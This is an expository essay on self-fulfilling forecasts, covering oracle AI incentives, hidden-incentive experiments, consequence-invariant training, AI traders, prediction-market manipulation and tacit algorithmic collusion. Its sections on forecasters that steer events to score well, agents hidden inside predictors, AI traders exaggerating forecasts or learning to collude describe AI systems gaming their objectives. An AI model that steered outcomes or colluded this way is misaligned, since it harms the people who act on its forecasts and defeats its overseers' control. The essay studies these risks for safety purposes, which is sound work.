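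Maxwell gives the example of a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, which would correct the price and make her wrong. She drops the column and looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell argues that this search is an extra step that somebody has to add to plain prediction.

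Evan Hubinger answered that training might lead a model to identify itself with the Predict-O-Matic even if nobody designed it to. Machine learning favours simple models, and a model that contains both its own prediction machinery and a separate description of that machinery stores the same information twice. Merging the two would make the model simpler, and the merged model would in effect treat the Predict-O-Matic as itself. Maxwell replied that training data are seldom about the model, so there may be no separate description to merge. They did not resolve the disagreement.

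Lukas Finnveden agreed that a model trained on a predefined set of situations and outcomes, and then frozen, would probably stay dualist. But if developers have the model forecast the future and compute its loss once the outcomes are known, models that account for their own effects will do better, and training may select them. The developers might think they were doing ordinary supervised learning when their method was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions. Finnveden noted, however, that gradient descent computes its corrections as though the data were constant. A cruder algorithm that tries random changes until something works does not treat the data this way.

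In the candidate example, live training by gradient descent moves the forecast to 70% when each batch of results is held fixed. Trial and error on the realised scores moves it to 85%, because those scores include the forecast's effect on voters. Reinforcement learning on questions that were resolved before the model answered gives no reward for influence, whatever the algorithm. Training rewards steering when the forecast can affect the outcome and the training method credits the forecast with that effect.

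Vanessa Kosoy showed how far a forecaster could drift without meeting the second condition. Her machine learns how often A and B happen, treats every round as an independent draw, and predicts by sampling from its estimate. But its predictions affect the outcome. A prediction of B always comes true, while a prediction of A comes true 99% of the time. If the machine predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the machine raises its estimate for B. With full retraining after every round, that estimate rises from 50% to 75% in 69 rounds. The one-point difference in how often the two predictions come true eventually leads the machine to predict B every time, although it never represents its own influence.

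Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example needs no live training. The forecaster's only description of itself is that it is the metal box on the desk, which makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paper clips. Its owner asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well he protects them, which depends on the forecast he receives. The forecaster therefore predicts what a box of that description would output. This is the lowest self-fulfilling probability, since an owner who distrusts digital storage uses more paper, and so more paper clips. The forecaster outputs this number, the owner neglects his records, and the forecast is correct. The forecaster isn't designed to increase the number of paper clips, but by basing its forecast on the description, it makes the description true.

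The weak point of this example is that it doesn't explain where such an odd self-description would come from. A language model could get one from text about AI in its training data. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, includes a January 2025 report from Anthropic that training on documents about reward hacking (gaming a score) induces reward hacking. Reward hacking is quite different from forecasting, but the report gives some evidence that descriptions in training data can change a model's behaviour.

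Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), conceded that keeping a forecaster ignorant of itself does not rule out self-fulfilling prophecies. A forecaster might treat another system's predictions as always correct. If it keeps revising its own forecast until all the parts are consistent, it will tend to arrive at a self-consistent prediction for that system. Two forecasters that have no model of themselves but receive each other's predictions could move towards a self-consistent forecast in the same way.

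### What past data leave open

Finnveden and Maxwell agreed about a frozen model trained on old data, but people may still read such a model's predictions once it is in use. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue that training doesn't determine what the model would then do. The historical data contain no case in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, so several quite different policies fit the data equally well and behave differently only in live use.

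| Policy the model may have learned | What it would do in live use |
|---|---|
| Report its estimate | Give a self-consistent forecast if it allows for its readers, with no preference among several |
| Maximise the expected score of this forecast | Exaggerate, or choose the most predictable outcome it can cause |
| Maximise total accuracy over all its forecasts | Also steer towards a rapid stream of easy questions |
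| Minimise total error over all its forecasts | Also steer towards fewer questions |
| Score well in hindsight | Use later opportunities to make earlier forecasts come true |

Every policy in the table gives the same answers about the past, so a developer can't use accuracy on old data to tell which one the model has learned. This undercuts any claim that training on fixed data guarantees a harmless forecaster, but it doesn't show that a harmful one is likely. Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect the first policy. An honest reporter and a score-maximiser both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also calculate which report would score highest. On past data that extra calculation always returns the honest estimate, so training that favours simple models should tend to leave it out.

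This argument is compatible with Hubinger's earlier appeal to simplicity, which seems to support the other side. A model could identify itself correctly, foresee how people will react to its answer, and still report its estimate without comparing scores. Self-knowledge gives a forecaster the means to steer, but the forecaster has a motive only if it also chooses among possible answers by how well they would score.

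In the comments, Hudson said he thought an oracle trained this way would more likely than not consider each forecast in isolation, but that nothing in the training pushes towards this and that no available method could guarantee it. The case for fixed data is therefore probabilistic, because the training removes the reward for steering but whether a model steers anyway depends on how it generalises.

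### Four ways that steering could still arise

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model might come to steer even though nobody trains it on the effects of its forecasts. The paper proposes competition between forecasters as a remedy.

Learned search is the most direct route to steering. A model might generate several possible forecasts, estimate the score each would earn, and output the best, either by design or because it learned to do so in training. On past data, this search leads it to output its honest estimate. In live use, it outputs 85% for the candidate, provided that its estimates account for how her voters respond to the forecast. In 2019, Kosoy described a more worrying variant, in which one of the hypotheses inside a forecaster is itself an agent with goals. The agent predicts well to gain weight in the forecaster, until it can use a single forecast to advance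 those goals.

The table illustrates how a motive to steer could arise through generalisation, when a model learns entirely from history and is then deployed where it can detect that its answers affect events. Such a motive could also arise if developers build powerful models without gradient-based updating. The protection described at the start of this section is a side effect of the training method, because gradient descent on recorded outcomes omits the term for influence. A method that tries variations and keeps whatever scores well in live use would include it.

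The remaining route is selection among finished or half-finished models, whether by an automated procedure or by economic competition. Training may have given none of them a motive to steer, but those whose forecasts happen to move events in a way that raises their scores are kept. Selection works faster the more their scores rise, so it is slow where forecasts have little influence and much faster where people react strongly to them. Suppose one forecaster always announces 70% for candidates like the one above and another always announces 85%, each in its own set of races. The second scores higher by 0.018 on average, but scores vary so much by chance from race to race that each forecaster would need about 6,000 races before the gap was twice its standard error. If one newspaper always printed 10% for banks like the one in the example and another always printed 100%, about 330 banks each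 would be enough.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the selection route on very small models. They call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as though it were absent, and wanted to know which training methods would reveal it.

The first test is a forecasting problem. At each step the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A learner can therefore make its next task easier by adding about 0.25 to its current squared error. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

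Krueger and colleagues got a different result when they added population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also varies the learners' training settings at random. Large populations often learned to make the bad guess, even though the loss function had not changed.

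The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a full point off the next. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect. The baseline learners did so without population-based training, but large populations trained with it often cooperated, and more often when the intervals between replacements were short.

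One result counts against the view that only an outer layer of selection leads a system to steer. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. They used no population of learners and gave future rounds no weight, yet in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its rewards for cooperating mostly came when it had also cooperated the round before, and its rewards for defecting mostly came when it had also defected the round before. Its reward estimates for the two actions were therefore about equal. A forecaster that compared the average realised scores of its past announcements could learn from the effects of its own influence in the same way, without planning ahead.

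In a simulated news recommender, showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

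As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence benefits whichever learner arrives next. This restored near-normal behaviour in the two simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every step. It did not work well in the recommender. These experiments are now old, and the models were tiny, with a single adjustable number for the policy in the dilemma. The researchers also built the opportunity for influence into every environment. The results show that changing the training method can bring out steering without changing the loss function, but they don't show how often this would happen in a large language model.

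### Consequence-invariant training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the fixed-data argument into a design rule that training should be consequence-invariant. This means that a model is never rewarded, penalised or selected because of the real-world effects of its deployed outputs. The paper's predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed dataset and a prior (the probabilities it starts from).

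Besides rewards for good outcomes, the rule forbids some ways of choosing between models. Developers often save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the best. They may compare checkpoints on the fixed dataset, but they may not deploy them and keep the one with the lowest error, because the low error might come from that checkpoint's influence on events. They may still train the predictor to answer questions about what would follow if it published a certain forecast, but the training signal must treat the publication as given, so that it can't reward forecasts for their effects.

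The formal definition relies on symmetry. If a relabelling of possible futures, such as swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses, leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%. All forecasts in that range come true, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop a predictor from driving the number to +5 and holding it there. A predictor with the mirror symmetry can't do this, because it must reverse any push when the number is at the same distance on the other side of zero. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

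They use the rule to support a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Their system has a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the predictor itself estimates would raise the risk of some specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise that risk by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. At every step of training,

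probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The two factors are defined using bands of predictors, grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when predictors are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

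Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, it would have to pass 10,000 replies that it should have stopped. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10 to the power −20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors of a trained network tend to have common causes. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make thousands of these mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this, saying that harmful predictors could stop being rare if harmful errors line up with the directions in which predictors vary most freely.

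They argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only through accidental correlations. The argument is plausible but unproved, and nobody can compute either factor in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The full safety case also needs a neutral prior and dataset, and a guardrail that would be adequate if the predictor's answers were ideal.

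Even if all of this holds, the bound doesn't protect the bank in the newspaper example, because it covers harms that take many coordinated errors, and a single accurate forecast of 90% can cause a run. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between self-consistent forecasts to software outside the predictor, and that software must follow explicit, audited criteria.

### When the effects return as data

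The rule lets developers train on the observed effects of a deployed forecast only by adding them to the dataset for the next training run, as ordinary observations. Each run then satisfies the rule, but the series of runs is a form of repeated retraining, and the bound covers only a single run on a fixed dataset. The bound also assumes a neutral dataset, which is harder to ensure when an earlier predictor helped cause the events in it.

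Whether the series drifts towards panic depends on what the records contain. If they show only that a bank had a run, the next predictor will treat the panic as a fact about banks of that kind, and a first forecast of 61% can lead to 90% as before. If they also include what the newspaper printed, a predictor that treats publication as a cause, as Bengio and colleagues require, can start to learn the reaction function. But it needs varied forecasts to learn from. If the newspaper has printed 90% for years, the records contain no evidence about what would follow a forecast of 10%.

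Adding these observations changes what the next predictor expects without rewarding it for any outcome, so it doesn't by itself create a motive to steer. It does supply the knowledge a forecaster would need to steer, which makes it more important to follow Bengio and colleagues' rule that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors. A developer can follow that rule when choosing checkpoints and still break it by abandoning a design after a year of poor live scores. Customers also select on deployment outcomes when they move to the forecaster with the best record, and rules about training don't bind them.

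## Forecasters that trade on their forecasts: price effects and leaked information

Trading firms routinely select forecasters on live results. They pay them according to profit, drop those that lose money, and may train an AI directly on profit. Profit depends on what happens after a trade, including the trade's own effects, so selecting on profit breaks the rule that Bengio and colleagues propose.

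Profit also creates a different incentive from a score. A forecaster rewarded by a symmetric proper score gains by making an event more predictable, in whichever direction is easier. A trader gains when what it bought turns out to be worth more than it paid, so it benefits only if the event goes one way and earns nothing from predictability itself.

### How far a trader moves the price

Suppose a share trades at $100 and a forecaster believes that it is worth $110. Each share it buys raises the price by $0.01. To keep things simple, it places a single order and pays the final price for every share. If it buys x shares, its expected profit is

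x × (110 − 100 − 0.01x) = 10x − 0.01x².

Profit is highest at 500 shares, where it reaches $2,500. The price is then $105, halfway from $100 to $110, so half of the forecaster's private information is public. The forecaster keeps the other half to itself because each further share would raise the cost of all the others. Buying 1,000 shares would raise the price to $110 and reduce the profit to zero.

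Influence is purely a cost to this trader, which would make more money if its orders didn't move the price. But a share's price can affect what the share is worth. A company with a high share price can raise money cheaply and reassure its lenders. Suppose that the value rises by $0.30 for each dollar on the price:

value = 110 + 0.3 × (price − 100).

The expected profit becomes 10x − 0.007x², and the best trade grows to about 714 shares. The price rises to $107.1, the value to $112.1 and the profit to $3,571.

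Some of this growth doesn't involve steering. A trader could treat the value as fixed when choosing its order, then revise the order until the assumed value was correct. It would buy about 588 shares and make $3,460. This is the trading equivalent of a self-consistent forecast. A trader that steers buys 126 more shares because they raise the value of all the shares it holds, which increases its profit by about 3%. With stronger feedback, it would trade far more. If the value rose by $0.90 for each $1 increase in the price, the steering trader would buy 5,000 shares and push the price to $150, making each share worth $155. If the value rose by a full dollar, the formula would set no limit on the trade, though in practice the trader would run out of money or sellers.

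### Holding a bet while publishing a forecast

The conflict is greater when a forecaster both holds a bet and publishes its forecast. Suppose the forecaster owns 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the candidate wins, and her true chance of winning is f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7) when it announces p. If it announces 70%, the contracts are worth $7,000 on average. If it announces 100%, her chance rises to 79% and the contracts are worth $7,900, a gain of $900. A forecaster that held 10,000 contracts on her defeat would gain $2,100 on average by announcing 0% rather than 70%, because that cuts her chance to 49%.

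A proper score gives little protection here. Both announcements earn the same quadratic score, so the forecaster could collect the $900 without lowering its score. Paying for accuracy alone, as Boeken and colleagues suggest, helps more but still leaves some room for exaggeration. If the forecaster pays a fine of K dollars times its squared error, the first percentage point of exaggeration adds $30 to the value of the contracts, while the fine starts from zero and grows with the square of the error. Limiting the exaggeration to one percentage point requires a K of about $306,000, or twice that if the forecaster doubles its holding.

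When several forecasts are self-consistent, no fine for inaccuracy can stop a forecaster from publishing the one that benefits it most. Suppose the newspaper's owner holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the bank suffers a run, and that a forecast of either 10% or 90% would be accurate once printed. Printing 90% instead of 10% adds $8,000 to the contracts' expected value without making the forecast less accurate.

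Readers who know that a forecaster has bet on its own forecast can discount the forecast, which reduces its influence. Disclosing the bet is therefore useful, but only if readers learn of it before they react.

### Bettors who changed the outcome

Traders appear to have moved Bitcoin's price to win bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Anyone who holds the contract can try to change the result by buying or selling Bitcoin. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window jumped by about 50%. The jump was 3.9 times as large in windows where the two sides were nearly level, when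 a push was most likely to decide the result. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders did not reflect real news.

Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600 windows. In ordinary windows, a side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In the selected windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late flow ran against it. The researchers attribute the pushes to 821 wallets out of about 243,000. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the selected windows and broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the selected windows.

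The wallet figures are the weaker part of the evidence, because Dai and colleagues selected wallets that had profited in those windows and couldn't observe the traders' intentions. But they have good answers to the most obvious innocent explanation, that traders were hedging their contracts. A hedger would build up a position gradually, and would have almost nothing left to hedge once one side was nearly certain to win.

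A rule change in August 2026 provided a further test. Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for a sixth as much. Late pushes against the favourite then succeeded no more often than in normal windows. Over the 79 days before the change, the same method had identified 921 wallets with $7.4 million in total profits. Those wallets made $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Their profits would probably have fallen anyway, because the method had selected them for past success, but this selection can't explain why the pushes stopped deciding results.

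Other bettors have apparently tampered with the measurement used to settle a bet, without changing the event itself. Polymarket used a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the daily temperature in Paris. Users won bets on unexpected temperature spikes on two occasions in April 2026, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each contract was more than double the usual volume. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering.

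In March 2026, Polymarket bettors tried to force a reporter to change his account of an event they had bet on. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile struck open ground outside Jerusalem on a day when Polymarket users were betting on whether such a strike would happen. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian describes how bettors threatened to kill him unless he rewrote the story. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes one message warning him that he had "90 minutes left to update the lie".

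US law requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, reaffirmed in 2026 that this applies to contracts on events. Dai and colleagues argue that short contracts on asset prices raise the concern behind that standard. *CFTC Committee Raises Prediction Market Manipulation Concerns* (Janvrin, 2026) reports that manipulation was also a main subject when the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee first met in August 2026. Terry Duffy, who heads the exchange operator CME Group, questioned whether some markets are too easy to manipulate, though an industry executive's opinion has less weight than a finding by the regulator.

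None of these cases required an AI, or even a good forecast. They show that people will try to change an outcome when a bet makes it worthwhile and the outcome depends on something easy to influence, such as ten seconds of trading, a single sensor or one news report. An AI trader rewarded only for profit would have the same incentive, and could look for such outcomes across thousands of contracts.

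### An oracle that the market trusts

A forecaster that never trades can still move a market if its readers act on its forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein imagine a highly trusted oracle asked to predict the stock market. People would buy if it predicted a rise and sell if it predicted a fall, so either prediction would come true, like the newspaper's 10% and 90%. They also point to existing prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic or research partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either might affect whether anyone gets in touch.

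How long such an effect lasts depends on what the oracle predicts. Next week's share price depends largely on what people are willing to pay next week, so a trusted forecast of it can fulfil itself even if the company doesn't change. A forecast of the company's profits in five years can fulfil itself only if the share price affects the business, as in the example with the feedback of 0.3.

An investor with a famous record, such as Warren Buffett, can influence prices through trades alone. If Buffett buys a company's shares, others may follow and push the price up further, which makes the purchase look wise. If the company's earnings later disappoint, the price falls back, so the forecast fulfilled itself only temporarily.

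The same investor's pessimism can be self-defeating. Suppose he expects poor returns from private equity, the business of buying and managing companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. He avoids it, and other investors withdraw their money too. A private-equity fund that could have financed ten deals, with returns of 20%, 18% and so on down to 2%, would have averaged 11%. With half the money, it finances only the best five and averages 16%. At first, though, the withdrawals lower the price of shares in private-equity firms, so his pessimism can seem justified until the higher returns appear.

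Both effects should weaken with repetition. Investors who have seen the pattern several times will sell sooner after a pessimistic forecast and buy back sooner, until little of the price swing remains. They can't learn this way when the forecast is about an event that happens only once.

### How an unpublished forecast gets out

A rival who sees the order for 500 shares, and knows that this trader always stops halfway to its own estimate, can work out the estimate of $110 exactly by doubling the price movement and adding it to the starting price. In a real market, other people's orders hide some of this information, and informed traders limit their trades to avoid revealing it.

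Bets by insiders show how much trading on an unpublished judgement can reveal. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found a major spike in bets on the war an hour before the American strikes began. Prosecutors have charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting that the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro would be captured (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes such trades as broadcasting secrets to the world.

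Anyone watching the odds could have suspected an attack, though a spike in betting doesn't prove that insiders placed the bets. If the people under threat had been watching, they might have used an hour's warning to move. A correct private forecast could then have helped prevent the attack it predicted, but only because somebody bet on it.

The owner's other actions can also reveal a forecast. Suppose a bank uses an AI to judge which other banks are at risk, and quietly stops lending to one of them. Other lenders notice and stop lending as well, and a run begins. Nobody published the AI's estimate, so a rule against publishing it would not have prevented the run.

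Other AI systems can also take a forecast into account. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as though nobody will see its own forecast, but allows for the effect of people seeing the other's. Each adjusts to the other's answer until they reach a self-consistent forecast. Hiding one forecast changes little when a similar one is public. Even a single oracle's hidden answer can leak if users reword the question and ask again, because the answers to the two versions are logically connected.

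Finally, a forecast can enter the training data of later models through prices, news stories and the outputs of other AI systems. A model trained on the price of $105 may treat it as the market's independent judgement, although an earlier model's order caused the entire rise from $100. If the later model then agrees with the market, its developers may take this as confirmation when they are partly comparing one AI forecast with another.

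### Copying and crowding

Some companies sell information about successful traders so that customers can copy their trades. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) lists services that rank cryptocurrency and prediction-market wallets by past profits or win rates and monitor their transactions. According to the paper, systematic evidence on whether copying is profitable in prediction markets is still limited. But copiers multiply the effect of a forecaster's trades whether or not the copying is profitable.

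If enough traders copy its trades, a forecaster can make money without knowing anything about what a stock is worth. Suppose a stock is correctly priced at $100, and the forecaster buys 500 shares, which raises the price to $105, and pays that price for each share. Its followers then buy 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $115. The forecaster sells its 500 shares, which lowers the price to $110, and receives $110 for each, making $2,500. In this simple market, the scheme is profitable whenever followers buy more than one share for each share the forecaster buys. The followers' losses should eventually drive them away, but a firm that selects forecasters on profit might promote this one before that happens.

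Crowding occurs when many systems reach the same conclusion independently. Suppose nine copies of one model value the $100 share at $110, and each buys 500 shares as if it were trading alone. Together they push the price to $145, and each loses $17,500 even though the forecast was correct. Even two copies would eliminate the profit, since their 1,000 shares would take the price to $110.

If the nine copies took each other's trades into account, each would buy 100 shares and make $100, and the price would stop at $109. This would prevent crowding, but the copies could still share a mistake. If the share was really worth only $100, they would still push the price to $109, and an observer might mistake them for nine separate traders who agreed. Nine different forecasters would be less likely to make the same mistake at once.

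Large groups of traders that share a model already exist. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026, in a market of 12 tokens. Every account ran the same language model, Qwen3-235B. Users could configure their agents and write strategies for them, which would make the trades less alike, but a flaw in the shared model could still cause errors across many accounts.

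### What competition does to influence

A forecaster that can't move the market has no reason to try to steer it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, note that a prediction may not affect outcomes if the forecaster has no economic power. Most traders have almost no such power, and Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove a result about whole markets.

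In their model, each trader submits a forecast and receives a proper score. The market's forecast is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and this average determines the true probability. A trader with a share w of the capital therefore faces only w times the usual influence slope. Under the quadratic score, the earlier formula for a single forecaster's error becomes

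p − q = w × f′ × (p − 0.5),

where p is that trader's best forecast, q is the true probability and f′ is the slope at the market's forecast. For the candidate, equal traders produce these results.

| Number of equal traders | Market forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 70.1% | 70.0% |

Adding a second trader removes almost two thirds of the error, and with 100 traders the market's forecast is very close to the self-consistent forecast of 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that the market's forecast gets arbitrarily close to self-consistent if every trader is small enough.

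A large trader can make the market's forecast less accurate. Suppose one trader has 60% of the capital and 40 others have 1% each. The large trader submits 75.9%, the small ones submit 71.3%, and the market shows 74.0%. The true probability is 71.2%, so each small trader's forecast is more accurate than the market's. A reader could get a better forecast by asking the small traders instead, but if everyone did that, the market's forecast would no longer be the one that influenced voters.

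The model assumes that traders each submit one forecast at the same time, that they all know the reaction function, and that none has private information. Oesterheld and colleagues don't show that a stable outcome always exists. Competition removes each trader's incentive to steer the outcome, but it doesn't ensure that the market settles on the calm forecast. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, a market of small traders could settle near 10%, 60% or 90%.

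Another reason to expect markets to resist manipulation is that when someone pushes a price away from the truth, other traders can profit by pushing it back. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a manipulator could make prices more accurate by raising the rewards for informed trading, and in which real attempts at manipulation had only brief effects. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a French trader's $45 million bet in 2024, which temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), however, a manipulated price can stay distorted because other traders learn from it and change their beliefs, although markets with more traders should be harder to manipulate.

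This defence works only if the event's outcome stays fixed while traders correct the price. In Polymarket's Bitcoin contract, someone who bet on the favourite after a late push had begun was trying to correct a price that was about to become right. When bettors can change the event itself, traders who try to correct the market may lose money.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competition also works only if the traders don't coordinate. In the $100 share example, nine informed traders acting independently buy 900 shares in total, push the price to $109 and earn $900 between them. If each bought only about 56 shares, the price would stay at $105 and they would share $2,500. Each would then be tempted to buy more, so the arrangement would last only if something deterred them from doing so.

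Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simulated AI traders can learn to hold back in this way without agreement, communication or intent. The traders used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that also exploited hidden incentives in the tests by Krueger and colleagues. They traded repeatedly in a version of a standard 1985 market model, in which informed traders' orders mix with those of uninformed traders. The AI traders' profits stayed above the competitive level, and prices reflected less of their information.

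One of the mechanisms is a price-trigger strategy, in which a trader holds back until the price suggests that another trader has stopped doing so, and then trades aggressively. The traders never exchange messages, but each can infer from the price roughly what the others did. Unlike in the earlier examples, the leaked information lets traders punish a competitor.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper itself rules out. The objection to the word is reasonable, and it matters to a court that has to find an agreement before it can punish anyone. But it makes no difference to someone who relies on the price, which is equally uninformative whether the traders conspired or each learned separately to hold back. A better reason for caution is that the experiment used simple learners in a simulated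 market, and traders built on language models may behave differently.

### AI traders in real markets

Studies of AI systems that trade real money have mostly involved small sums. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their capital there. On Polymarket, where they traded from February, they lost 1.1% on average. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which much stronger systems have since replaced, so these losses are a poor guide to what current models would earn.

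These results also don't show whether AI traders would steer. The rules limited each model to 15% of its account in any one market, or $1,500 at the start, and Zhang and colleagues say these positions were too small to influence prices materially. They also say the benchmark creates natural selection pressure, because accurate models gain money and inaccurate ones lose it. That is true with accounts this small, but if accounts were large enough to move prices, the same ranking would also reward models for their influence.

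AI traders may not have to discover for themselves how their trades move the price. In the experiments described in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), teams of language models trade in a prediction market, and the software shows them how far various possible trades would move the price. Traders need this information to know what an order will cost, but it also gives the models part of the knowledge that the theory of steering assumes. They would still have to work out how the price affects the event.

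*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) argues that regulators need to know which objectives lead AI traders to stabilise prices and which to destabilise them. It trains a separate agent by reinforcement learning for each type of trader, from arbitrageurs to market manipulators, and uses these agents to estimate how active each type would be under given market conditions. Distinguishing AI traders by objective is more useful than asking whether AI trading in general is safe, because two systems with the same forecasts can have opposite effects on price stability if their owners reward them differently.

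*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined cryptocurrency investment agents and found that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. One of them, TrueNorth, suggests trades and can help carry them out, but needs the user's approval. Requiring approval limits what such a system can do with a single account, but the system can still affect prices. If it suggests the same purchase to thousands of users and they approve it, their orders move the market as much as its own would have, and a cap on autonomous trading would not apply to those orders.

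## How strongly forecasts have been shown to move outcomes

How much a forecaster can gain by steering depends heavily on the influence slope. People who worry about steering and people who dismiss it therefore disagree partly about the size of that slope, which experiments could in principle measure.

### Why a good record says little about influence

Suppose a forecaster gives some candidates a 60% chance and others an 80% chance, and 60% of the first group and 80% of the second win. The forecaster may have judged the races well, and the forecasts may have had no effect (a slope of zero). Or voters may have made each forecast come true (a slope of 1). The forecaster's record is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how the same race would have gone under a different forecast, which no one can observe because each race happens only once.

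Researchers usually solve this by randomly assigning forecasts across many similar cases. They can show people different forecasts, or withhold the forecast from a random group. Withholding it measures the overall effect of publication, but researchers have to vary the forecast to measure how much the outcome changes as the forecast changes. If they can't randomize, they can look for a natural experiment, in which an accident or a rule change altered the forecast for reasons unrelated to the event.

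Measuring these effects takes many cases. If the slope is 0.3, raising a forecast by 10 points makes the event 3 points more frequent. For an event with a chance of about 70%, that difference is twice its standard error only with about 1,900 cases in each group. If the slope is 0.03, each group needs about 187,000 cases. A search engine has that many, but election researchers don't have that many elections, so they mostly measure what individual people believe or do.

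Estimates made without randomisation can be badly wrong. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a site where customers look for professionals to hire. Such a site normally lists the most suitable people first, so their high position and their suitability both bring them customers. When the company swapped positions at random, it found that position had a much smaller effect than it had previously estimated from non-randomised data.

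### Search results

A search ranking is a kind of forecast, since the engine puts the link predicted to suit the user best at the top. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how many of that link's clicks are due to its position. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly either left each Google or Bing results page alone or rearranged it before the volunteer saw it. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

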